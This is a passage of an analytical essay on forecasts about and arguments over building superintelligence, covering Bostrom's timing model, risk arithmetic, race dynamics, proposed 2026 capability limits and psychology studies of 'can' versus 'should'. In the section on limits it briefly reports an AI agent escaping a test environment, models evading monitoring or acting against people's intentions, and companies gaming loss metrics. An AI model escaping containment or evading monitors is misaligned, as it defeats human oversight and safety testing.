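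Because the ban has no end date, its length depends on facts that the signatories dispute. It is a pause for someone who thinks that scientists will solve the problem of control in five years, but permanent for someone who thinks the problem has no solution. The quotations in Hardin's release show this range. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio speaks of what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, although the text uses the stronger word "prohibition". The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If so, the scientific condition could never be met, but the press release defines superintelligence only by its performance.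 In *The perpetual technological cage*, another signatory appeals to fairness, arguing that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the Statement. 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, then said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which would count as opponents of the race everyone who was undecided or who wanted fast development with some rules. The 64% is the better measure of support for the Statement, though it covers only the safety condition.

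### The case for building it

The strongest argument on the other side starts from the roughly 170,000 deaths that already happen every day. Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". On this view, humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease later.

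Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would find cures for ageing, so that everyone had the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

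(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. In most cases the best delay is no more than a few years. It is longest when the risk starts high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch. For many cases in between, Bostrom suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

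Yudkowsky and Soares think that death is practically certain, which puts them above the 97% line, so their disagreement with Bostrom is largely about facts. A critic who puts the risk at 10% needs a different objection. One is that the model counts only people who are alive now. If future generations matter as well, the loss from extinction is far greater than eight billion lives, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can then be worthwhile. Another is that the comparison with an operation is too favorable, because a patient chooses for themselves, while a company that launched superintelligence would be imposing the risk on everyone, including people who had refused. Bostrom's calculation doesn't address this second objection, but the Statement's demand for public support does.

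The argument also depends on a forecast, unlike that of Yudkowsky and Soares. If superintelligence can't arrive before 2120, almost nobody alive today will live to benefit, so a model that counts only the interests of people alive today gives little reason to hurry. The model gives no reason to hurry if superintelligence is impossible.

In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that deciding which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and doubts he will survive the AI race to reach 65, so the interests of people now alive can also be a reason to slow down.

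### Who holds which combination

The three views about arrival and the two about pursuit can be combined in six ways, none of them contradictory. The table names one person for each combination that someone has clearly defended. "Likely" includes people who expect machine intelligence unless somebody stops it, even if they give no date.

Metzinger, Klotz, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are missing because their objections don't include a forecast. A copy of Bostrom's homepage from March 2026, kept by the Longterm Wiki, describes superintelligence as "presumably not very far off", but Bostrom is missing because he argues for building it quickly from a single moral standpoint, without giving a final verdict. Masayoshi Son, who heads the investment company SoftBank, is less guarded. Hanna and Bender quote him predicting AGI, then superintelligence, and "the beginning of our golden age" when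 he announced the Stargate investment in January 2025. Hanna and Bender belong under "unlikely soon" rather than "impossible" because on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, they describe AGI as "not inevitable nor possibly even real", and "possibly" leaves the question open.

Two cells are empty. One is for someone who thinks AGI is unlikely soon but worth pursuing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders come closest, because they work on AI despite their low forecast, but choosing a career isn't the same as arguing that people should build AGI. The other is for someone who thinks AGI is impossible and wants people to pursue it anyway. "Ought implies can" rules out a duty to succeed, but a person could still recommend the attempt for what researchers would discover along the way, as Brand discovered phosphorus.

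| View of arrival | Should be pursued | Should not be pursued |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | (empty) | Van Rooij and colleagues: nobody can in practice create human-like AI by learning from data, and cognitive scientists should return to using AI as a tool for building theories |
| Unlikely soon | (empty) | Hanna and Bender: AGI is not an imminent technology, and its pursuit diverts public money and attention |
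| Likely | Masayoshi Son: AGI is coming "very, very soon" and will solve problems that people never thought they could solve | Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence is coming at an unknown date unless people prevent it, and they should prevent it |

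## What does each claim imply for action, and how does action change the forecast?

Someone who is certain that machine intelligence is impossible has no reason to prepare for it, because money spent on controlling such a machine would be wasted. Someone who only thinks it unlikely may still have a good reason to prepare, just as people insure their homes against fires they will probably never have. Someone who thinks that nobody should build machine intelligence has a reason not to build it and to ask others not to, but needs a forecast to judge how urgent this is. That forecast depends partly on whether people choose not to build it.

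### What a small chance is worth

Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 units and has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units. A measure that halves the chance brings the expected loss down to 5, so it is worth up to 5 units. In general, a measure is worth buying if

cost < reduction in probability × size of the loss.

If the disaster has zero chance of happening, no measure against it is worth anything. But a person who is 95% sure of a proof that AGI is impossible may still give AGI a 2% chance of arriving by 2050. If they also think AGI would have a 10% chance of causing the disaster, the disaster has a 0.2% chance, and a measure that halves that chance is worth 1 unit. The impossibility claim therefore justifies spending nothing only if a person is completely sure of it. For anyone else, it justifies spending less, by an amount that depends on how much they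 doubt it.

The formula also assumes that the measure reduces the risk, but some measures might increase it. Dario Amodei helped found Anthropic to show that a company could build AI carefully and to press its rivals to do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits to "a real tension" in this plan, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. If the extra speed does more harm than the good example prevents, the reduction in probability is negative, and so is the plan's value.

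### Very small probabilities and very large losses

Reasoning from expected loss has the awkward consequence that a minute probability outweighs everything else if the possible loss is big enough. A one-in-ten-billion chance of losing 10¹⁵ units is an expected loss of 100,000 units, ten thousand times that of the 1% risk above. Human extinction can easily look like a loss that large to someone who counts all future generations. Anyone can make up a probability of one in ten billion, and evidence is unlikely to show that it should have been one in ten trillion.

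Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with more money than it holds. Pascal doubts it, so the mugger raises the promise until even a tiny chance of the reward is worth more than the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over. Most people think he has made a mistake, but they disagree about what it is.

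The economist Robin Hanson suggested that bigger promises deserve less belief. Few people can ever decide the fate of a billion others, so any particular person's chance of doing so should shrink as the number grows. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it requires people to distrust even strong evidence that they are in such an unusual position.

The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any probability below one in ten thousand as zero, since that was roughly a healthy 56-year-old's chance of dying within a day, and nobody that age worries about it. But a large risk can fall below that threshold when it is divided into short periods. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century is about one in 3.6 million per day, so someone who thought only a day ahead would never prepare for it. Other philosophers put a ceiling on how bad an outcome can be. That also blocks the mugger's argument,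 but near the ceiling, a disaster that kills twice as many people counts as hardly any worse.

People who worry about AI usually reply that their probabilities aren't tiny. Amodei's 10–25% chance of catastrophe is far above any threshold philosophers have proposed for ignoring a risk. This answers the mugging problem for anyone who accepts such estimates, but critics can still object that the estimates are made up. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a government that spends nothing is acting as if the chance were close to zero.

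It is better to try a range of probabilities. If the chance of losing 1,000 units is between 0.1% and 5%, a measure that halves it is worth between 0.5 and 25 units. If the measure costs 0.3 units, it is worth its cost throughout that range, and if it costs 30, it never is. People need to argue about the exact probability only when the cost falls between 0.5 and 25 units.

### How long preparation takes

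The right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. A low probability of machine intelligence in the next few years is therefore not enough to conclude, as people often do, that it is too soon to worry. Stuart Russell made this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody can say in advance how much time the work needs.

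Suppose everyone knew that AGI would arrive in exactly 40 years. If safeguards took five years to develop, people could safely wait 35 years before starting. If safeguards took 40 years, people would have to start today. When to start depends on how long safeguards take, so the forecast alone can't show that it is too early to prepare.

Suppose AGI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, as in the earlier example, and safeguards take 20 years. Nobody knows the real figures, but on these assumptions AGI has a 33% chance of arriving before the safeguards are ready if work starts now, and a 45% chance if work starts in ten years. Waiting for clear signs that AGI is close saves money only if the signs appear early enough to finish the safeguards in time, and anyone who proposes waiting should explain why they expect that.

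The opposing case is that early work may be useless because the thing it concerns doesn't exist yet. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes this argument about the 2023 proposals to pause AI development. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so a pause to study their dangers would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026, models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could now greatly reduce the risk.

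The argument is plausible for experiments on models, which need models worth studying. It is weaker for slow work that doesn't depend on them, such as negotiating treaties or training inspectors. It isn't an argument against all early research either, since Amodei was working on the risks of AI as early as 2016. It also depends on hindsight, because in 2023 nobody knew that the useful period for study would come three years later, or that it would come before the danger arrived.

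Early preparation could also distract people from present harms. Fortune's article on the AAAI survey describes an academic who is far more concerned about the harms of existing AI, such as discrimination. This objection can hold even if AGI is possible, because a worthwhile measure should wait if the same resources would prevent more harm elsewhere. But it applies only when the two causes compete for money and attention. They sometimes do, for example when a legislature has time for only one AI bill, but a rule that makes companies test their models could help with both. In the same article, Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, says that people should be thinking about AGI even if it emerges much later than company leaders expect.

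### Why 60% and 45% can agree

So far the chance of arrival has been a fixed number for people to act on, but their actions also change it. Let *A* stand for "AGI arrives by 2040" and *R* for "governments restrict the research". Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance without restriction and a 10% chance with it, and thinks that restriction has a 30% chance. The law of total probability gives the overall forecast:

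P(*A*) = P(*A* | not *R*) × P(not *R*) + P(*A* | *R*) × P(*R*)

= 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.45.

Someone who quotes 60% may therefore agree completely with someone who quotes 45%, because one of them is leaving politics out. Two people who both quote 45% may disagree about nearly everything if one holds the views above and the other thinks that restriction will never happen and that the technology is harder than it looks. Published forecasts also differ in what they leave out. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that science would continue undisturbed when forecasting high-level machine intelligence, whereas the 2043 estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders includes the chance that regulation derails progress.

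In this example, each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of restriction lowers the overall forecast by 5 points. If campaigners raised that chance from 30% to 60%, the forecast would fall from 45% to 30%, even though nobody had learned anything new about computers. If governments did restrict the research and 2040 passed without AGI, that would not make the 60% forecast wrong, because it assumed no restriction.

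Some people publish a forecast to prevent what it describes. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a document from Yudkowsky's research institute, gives much the same warning about superintelligence as Yudkowsky and Soares, and adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. If governments took the advice and everyone survived, many people would probably call the warning a false alarm, as they did with the Y2K bug after programmers fixed it. But Bensinger and colleagues and their critics would all have predicted survival in that case, so a successful ban would not settle the argument about the technology.

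The 10% also needs care, because "the chance of AGI if governments restrict research" has two meanings. It could refer to what a restriction would achieve, or to how often AGI arrives in the futures that contain a restriction. These can differ because governments are more likely to act in futures where AGI is visibly close. AGI might therefore be *more* common in futures with restrictions even if every restriction delayed it, just as streets full of open umbrellas are wetter than other streets even though umbrellas don't cause rain. The overall forecast should use how often AGI arrives in futures with a restriction, but someone deciding whether to restrict research needs to know what the restriction would do.

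### What could stop it

In a 2010 paper on the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, David Chalmers explicitly attached the condition "absent defeaters" to each of the argument's three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI before long, by which Chalmers meant within centuries. The second is that if there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that if there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.

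A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers divided defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters include resource shortages and disasters, such as a nuclear war that wrecks the world's technology. Motivational defeaters include people's disinclination to build such machines and active efforts to prevent it. A worldwide decision not to build superintelligence would therefore be a defeater and would not refute the argument.

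Evidence could still count against the argument, because Chalmers chose not to count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater. If he had, his conclusion would be that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it, which is trivial. If engineers tried for centuries, with enough resources and no interference, and still failed, they would have lacked the capacity, and the argument would be wrong. Chalmers was therefore making a claim about what people are able to do. He concluded that the main obstacles are likely to be "obstacles of motivation rather than obstacles of capacity", which is nearly the opposite of calling superintelligence inevitable.

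### Is machine intelligence inevitable?

Others do call it inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea through a century of writing about technology. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output had doubled regularly and proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1983 that people could be surer of the coming transformation than of the technical steps that would produce it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off. But he argues that each technology gives way to a faster one, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating, and he has called the result humanity's "destiny".

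Kurzweil's most persistent critic, Theodore Modis, thinks that progress as a whole will level off too. But his curves have also given wrong forecasts. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of users to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92% and still rising. Fisher and Severini conclude that such disputes are less about technology than about how history works, and that neither side can prove its view scientifically. A curve drawn through past data is an especially poor guide to whether people will decide to stop, since they may never have faced such a decision.

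Fisher and Severini make a good case against certainty, but they ask too much of people who merely think AGI is near. They expect such people to show that technology will keep progressing exponentially and that the pattern of history will stay much the same over the long term. Someone who expects AGI in three years only needs progress to continue for three more years. Bostrom's view, as they report it, is the more modest one that superintelligence will probably arrive if it is feasible and current trends continue, though neither condition is guaranteed.

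Of the arguments for inevitability, the one about competition deserves the most attention. Vinge added it in 1993, when he argued that the advantages of superintelligence are so great that people will stop at nothing to be first. Suppose each company or state able to build AGI has a 90% chance of holding back, and they decide independently. With five of them, the chance that all hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 20, it is 12%, so somebody will probably build it even though each one is likely to hold back.

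But they do not decide independently. A law binds every company in a country at once, and what each competitor does depends on what it expects from the others. Suppose a company faces one rival and values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 10 | 0 |
| Company builds | 8 | 4 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival stops. Stopping is worth 10*p* to the company, and building is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so stopping is better when *p* is above two thirds. A company that thinks its rival will probably build should build too, and a rival that reasons the same way will prove it right. If both are confident that the other will stop, both stop. The technology is the same in both cases. Fisher and Severini likewise conclude from history that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come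 to believe that it is.

If building alone is worth 12 to the company instead of 8, it does better by building whether or not its rival builds, so confidence that the rival will stop is not enough. Only an outside authority that punishes building or rewards stopping can then change the result. The argument from competition therefore depends on how much companies and states want to be first and on whether anyone can make them stop, both of which can change.

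Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, argued against inevitability in the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* by listing technologies that people have restrained despite strong incentives to develop them. Early genetic engineering researchers agreed to a moratorium in the 1970s and then to rules that prohibited some experiments. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. Many countries have slowed or abandoned nuclear power. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic enhancement of children, even though enhancement might give a country an advantage and no treaty binds all countries to abstain.

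These cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is useful and possible, but they don't show that a ban on AGI would last. The strep A restriction ended, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, for which he was later imprisoned. That breach had little effect on the world, whereas a single breach of a ban on superintelligence might defeat the ban's purpose. The incentives are probably stronger too, since no company ever stood to earn trillions of dollars from cloning people. But advanced AI needs huge data centres and chips that very few factories can make, and such facilities are easier to find than a small biology laboratory.

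### The limits proposed in late 2026

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever came close to calling superintelligence inevitable, describing it as "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They wrote that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might not work.

On November 30, 2026, two of them, Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, put the choice differently, saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before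 passing each one.

The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since something can be very hard to stop and still be worth slowing down. *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI post in which Altman and Brockman made the proposal, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But a commitment never to build superintelligence under some conditions makes sense only if not building it is possible. While others use competition as a reason to race, Altman and Brockman argue that it is a reason for shared rules, because cautious companies will fall behind without them. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

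To set the limits, OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. After each piece of text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The *loss* is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as choosing at random among four words. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures to start the process, although they help competitors see where it stands. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a staff member of the evaluation group METR says perplexity is a better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent progress comes from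 using the same computing power more efficiently.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Altman and Brockman's post four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but identified three drawbacks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains them. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

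Companies could also cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able. A limit on the first stage would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports Anthropic's concern, in its reply, that companies could use the time they gained to find better ways to train models. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

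On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Ivanov published an estimate of how much a perplexity limit could slow progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ten years of progress would then take about 19 years, or between 13 and 29 given the uncertainty in the estimate. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to those companies, particularly if they put all their effort into methods the limit doesn't restrict.

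Amodei also treats the pace as a choice, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how people build the technology, so action changes both the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance that it does harm. Yet Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the reasons offered support the second claim better than the first. The great benefits of AI and the belief that people can build it safely are reasons not to want a pause. Only the worry that authoritarian states would carry on concerns feasibility, and it doesn't show that a worldwide pause is impossible.

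As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each of its most advanced models before using the model for research that improves future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and slowing to 85, when the driver ought to stop. Over the six further generations that Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days. His complaint that Anthropic should do far more assumes that the company could slow down further.

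The proposals are better evidence of the companies' intentions than of what will happen. According to Constantin, OpenAI's post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Still, a forecast that considers only a ban or no restriction now leaves out a likely case. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 60% chance with no restriction, 40% with limits that slow progress, and 10% with a ban, and puts the chances of these policies at 50%, 30% and 20%. The overall forecast is 30% + 12% + 2% = 44%. This is close to the earlier 45%, but news that companies had agreed on a limit would change the two forecasts differently.

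## Why do people slide from one claim to another?

In 1950 Turing listed the objections he expected to the idea that machines might think. One of them, which he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". Someone who argues this way concludes that thinking machines are impossible because they would be bad. Logicians call this an appeal to consequences, and it is a fallacy because terrible things can exist, as smallpox did. The dreadful consequences may be an excellent reason not to build a thinking machine, but they aren't evidence that building one is impossible.

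Turing didn't think the argument was substantial enough to need refuting. He thought consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. But he did explain the argument's appeal by saying that people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and that if they are *necessarily* superior, they can't lose their position. He expected this feeling to be strong in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do. He said that people seldom put the argument so openly, though it affects "most of us who think about it at all".

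According to Turing, people who hold this objection would probably not be interested in any test of whether a machine thinks. So when nobody states the objection, it may be possible to spot it by asking what a machine would have to do to change the person's mind. Someone who relies on an argument about what machines can do should have an answer. Searle would say that no behaviour could be enough, but he gives an argument for that. Someone who relies on dread will probably have neither an answer nor an argument.

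Fear of superintelligence can be a valid reason to think it less likely if that fear leads governments to ban it. But people who comfort themselves by believing superintelligence is impossible have no reason to support a ban, so their fear doesn't make it less likely.

### Wrong acts that seem impossible

People also confuse "wrong" with "impossible" when they have nothing to fear. Phillips and Cushman (2017) report three studies of this in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*. Participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as Josh, whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various events were possible. The full set of 144 events included ordinary ones (Josh hails a taxi), improbable ones (he fixes the car by banging on it), physically impossible ones (he teleports), immoral ones (he sneaks onto public transport)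 and irrational ones (he sells the car for a ride). Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had time to reflect.

Participants called immoral acts impossible much more often under time pressure. Two popular accounts of the research both report a large effect of speed but give different rates. Phillips's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, in TheScienceBreaker, reports that people judged almost 40% of immoral and irrational acts impossible when answering quickly, but rarely did so on reflection. The Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports as many as half of immoral acts when answering quickly and a quarter on reflection. A quarter isn't rare, so it is unclear how often people still make this judgment when they stop to think.

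The other two studies extended the result. The pattern was similar when participants judged what someone "could", "might" or "may" do. Phillips and Cushman then looked at judgments that depend on what else a person could have done, such as whether someone was forced to act. These judgments matched people's quick answers about possibility better than their considered ones (summarized in Phillips, 2017).

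This may help explain why some people find it natural to call machine intelligence inevitable. Suppose a company says it had no choice but to build AGI because its rivals were building it too. The company could have stopped, but thought that would be foolish. If listeners leave out foolish options when they consider what the company could have done, they will agree that it was forced, and will have moved from "stopping would be irrational" to "nobody can stop" without noticing. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI companies, though.

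Phillips thinks that treating bad options as impossible is a useful shortcut. Josh could try infinitely many things, and he saves time by considering only those that would work and be worth doing. Cushman adds that it may be easier to behave well if wrong acts seem impossible, because admitting the possibility might make them tempting. Both explanations are about people choosing their own actions. The shortcut is dangerous when predicting what others will do, since a bank that treated robbery as impossible would not buy a vault. Arguments about AI are usually about what somebody else will build.

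Participants may have answered correctly, given what they took the question to mean. On Kratzer's account of words like "can", a person who says that Josh can't steal a car may mean that stealing one is incompatible with decent behaviour. In a hurry, participants might have taken "possible" to mean "a real option for Josh". The error would then be to read their answer as a claim about what could happen. It is easy to make the same error when someone says that we "can't" build superintelligence.

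The basic effect has held up in at least one careful replication. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, used a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan for a study before the researchers have any results. They found that the effect varied with how immoral the act was. They also moved the task to a war, where killing enemy fighters is permissible but killing civilians is not. They expected these different rules to change what seemed possible, but the war setting did not have the influence they predicted.

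### Unlikely acts that seem wrong

People also slide in the other direction, from judging something unlikely or impossible to judging it wrong. *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* describes a study in which 584 people in the United States judged whether 240 acts in 12 stories were morally permissible, again either at speed or after reflection. In one story, Emily is about to serve a cake to her son's class when she realizes it contains nuts, to which one child is allergic. She could serve ice cream instead, lie about the nuts, zap them out of the cake, or discover a nut-free cake in the house. Participants were more likely to say that improbable, irrational and impossible acts were not permissible when they answered at speed than after reflection, even though there is nothing morally wrong with an improbable act such as finding a spare cake. A second group of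 192 people judged whether the same acts were possible, and their quick answers were closely related to the first group's quick moral judgments.

People in a hurry also distinguished less between moral questions. Each participant in the first group answered one of five questions, such as whether an act was morally acceptable, whether it should be allowed, or whether someone should do it. Across the immoral acts, the average correlation between the answers to any two questions was 0.83 when people answered quickly and 0.23 when they reflected, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In a quick poll about AI, someone who thinks that AGI research is a bad idea but that governments should not forbid it may therefore give the same answer to "should companies do this?" and "should the law allow it?"

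### What children say

Young children make these mistakes even without time pressure. In a 2017 study by Phillips and Paul Bloom, children aged four to seven judged whether events could happen. Some events were improbable (being given 100 identical shirts), some impossible (turning a hat into a candy bar) and some immoral (taking a ball from another child). The four- and five-year-olds judged the immoral events impossible as often as the truly impossible ones.

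Shtulman and Phillips (2018), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, interviewed 80 children and 101 adults about eight problems. In one, Melissa doesn't want to go to school because she misses her mother. The events included her snapping her fingers to make it Saturday (impossible), persuading her mother to come to all her classes (improbable), going to school in her pajamas (unconventional), and lying that the school is closed (immoral). The table gives the share of events that each group said could happen in real life.

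| Kind of event | Children under 6 | Children over 6 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 31% | 14% | 2% |
| Improbable | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| Unconventional | 56% | 91% | 97% |
| Immoral | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The younger children called nearly half of the immoral events impossible. They also said that about half of the impossible events, such as floating in the air, would be wrong to do. They might have misunderstood the questions, so Shtulman and Phillips ran a second study with 74 children and 78 adults. They asked whether an event would need magic and whether someone could get punished for it, since "magic" and "punishment" are harder to mix up. The results were much the same. Shtulman and Phillips conclude that people have to learn the distinction between what could happen and what should.

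The adults' answers in the table are the most relevant to published arguments about AI, because these adults weren't in a hurry. They called 17% of the improbable events impossible, but only 4% of the immoral ones. They were psychology and cognitive science students at one American college, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the results suggest that people with time to think are more likely to slide from "unlikely" to "impossible" than from "wrong" to "impossible".

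### From "it has never happened" to "it can't"

Turing described this slide too. People often told him, usually without support, that no machine would ever be kind, fall in love or learn from experience. He thought they had seen machines that were ugly and useless for anything but a single purpose, and had concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

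Real children do seem to reason this way. Shtulman and Phillips summarize a line of research, including a 2007 study by Shtulman and Susan Carey, in which preschoolers denied that a person could own a lion as a pet or drink onion juice. Young children can distinguish unlikely from impossible in some cases. Shtulman and Carey found that they know they could draw a red marble, but not a yellow one, from a bag with one red marble and ten blue ones. They have trouble with strange combinations of familiar things. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* reports that children give similar answers about what could happen and what has happened, although they are slightly more willing to say that a person could have a pet peacock than that anyone has ever had one.

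A thinking machine is also a strange combination of familiar things. Nobody can count the ways to build one as they could count marbles in a bag, so adults may rely on what they have seen machines do.

Children explain why something is impossible differently as they get older. Asked why nobody can walk through a wall, four-year-olds say that you would hit your head, or that you could use the door. Ten-year-olds say that walls are hard and so are people. The younger children describe what would normally happen, while the older ones name the fact that prevents it. Good arguments that AGI is impossible differ from bad ones in the same way. "No machine has ever had common sense" describes what normally happens. Lucas, like van Rooij and colleagues, at least tried to name something that prevents machine intelligence, so critics could check whether it does.

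### When "can" sounds like "probably will"

Sometimes the speaker makes a careful claim and the listener hears a different one. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how a product's performance varied and had them write sentences about it using "can" or "will". For laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, the highest value, often adding "up to". In a fifth experiment, people understood "can" to mean "possible" but also took the outcome to be probable. This is a problem because speakers mostly use "can" for extreme outcomes, which are usually improbable.

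Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. Asked how soon it might come, the researcher says, "We can have AGI by 2030." This is true as the researcher means it, with 2030 as the early end of a range. A journalist takes it as a prediction and reports that AGI will probably arrive by 2030. If 2030 passes without AGI, critics will say the researcher's forecast failed, even though the researcher thought AGI by then was unlikely.

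The effect may be stronger for bad news. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen asked participants to estimate how often the effects of cosmetics and drugs occur. Participants judged side effects that "can" happen to be more frequent than the intended benefits. If people hear claims about AI the same way, "AI can wipe out humanity" will sound more probable than "AI can cure cancer", even when the speaker thinks both are equally likely.

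"Unlikely" has the opposite problem. People typically use it for chances of 10% to 40%, the same range that Grace and colleagues gave it in their survey of AI researchers. But Juanchich et al. describe experiments in which people also used it for outcomes beyond the maximum, which had no chance of happening. In the battery example, this would be like calling a four-hour battery life "unlikely". So if a forecaster calls AGI by 2040 unlikely, meaning a 30% chance, some readers may think the forecaster has ruled it out.

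### Asking the same people both questions

These experiments concern cars, cakes, marbles and batteries, not machine intelligence. Some answers were given within 1.5 seconds, while people who write books about AI have much longer to form a view. Most of the immoral acts in the experiments are things that one person could obviously do, so the closest match in arguments about AI is a prediction about people, such as "nobody would build a machine that might kill everyone". The experiments are weaker evidence about why people believe that no machine could ever think, because that is a claim about machines.

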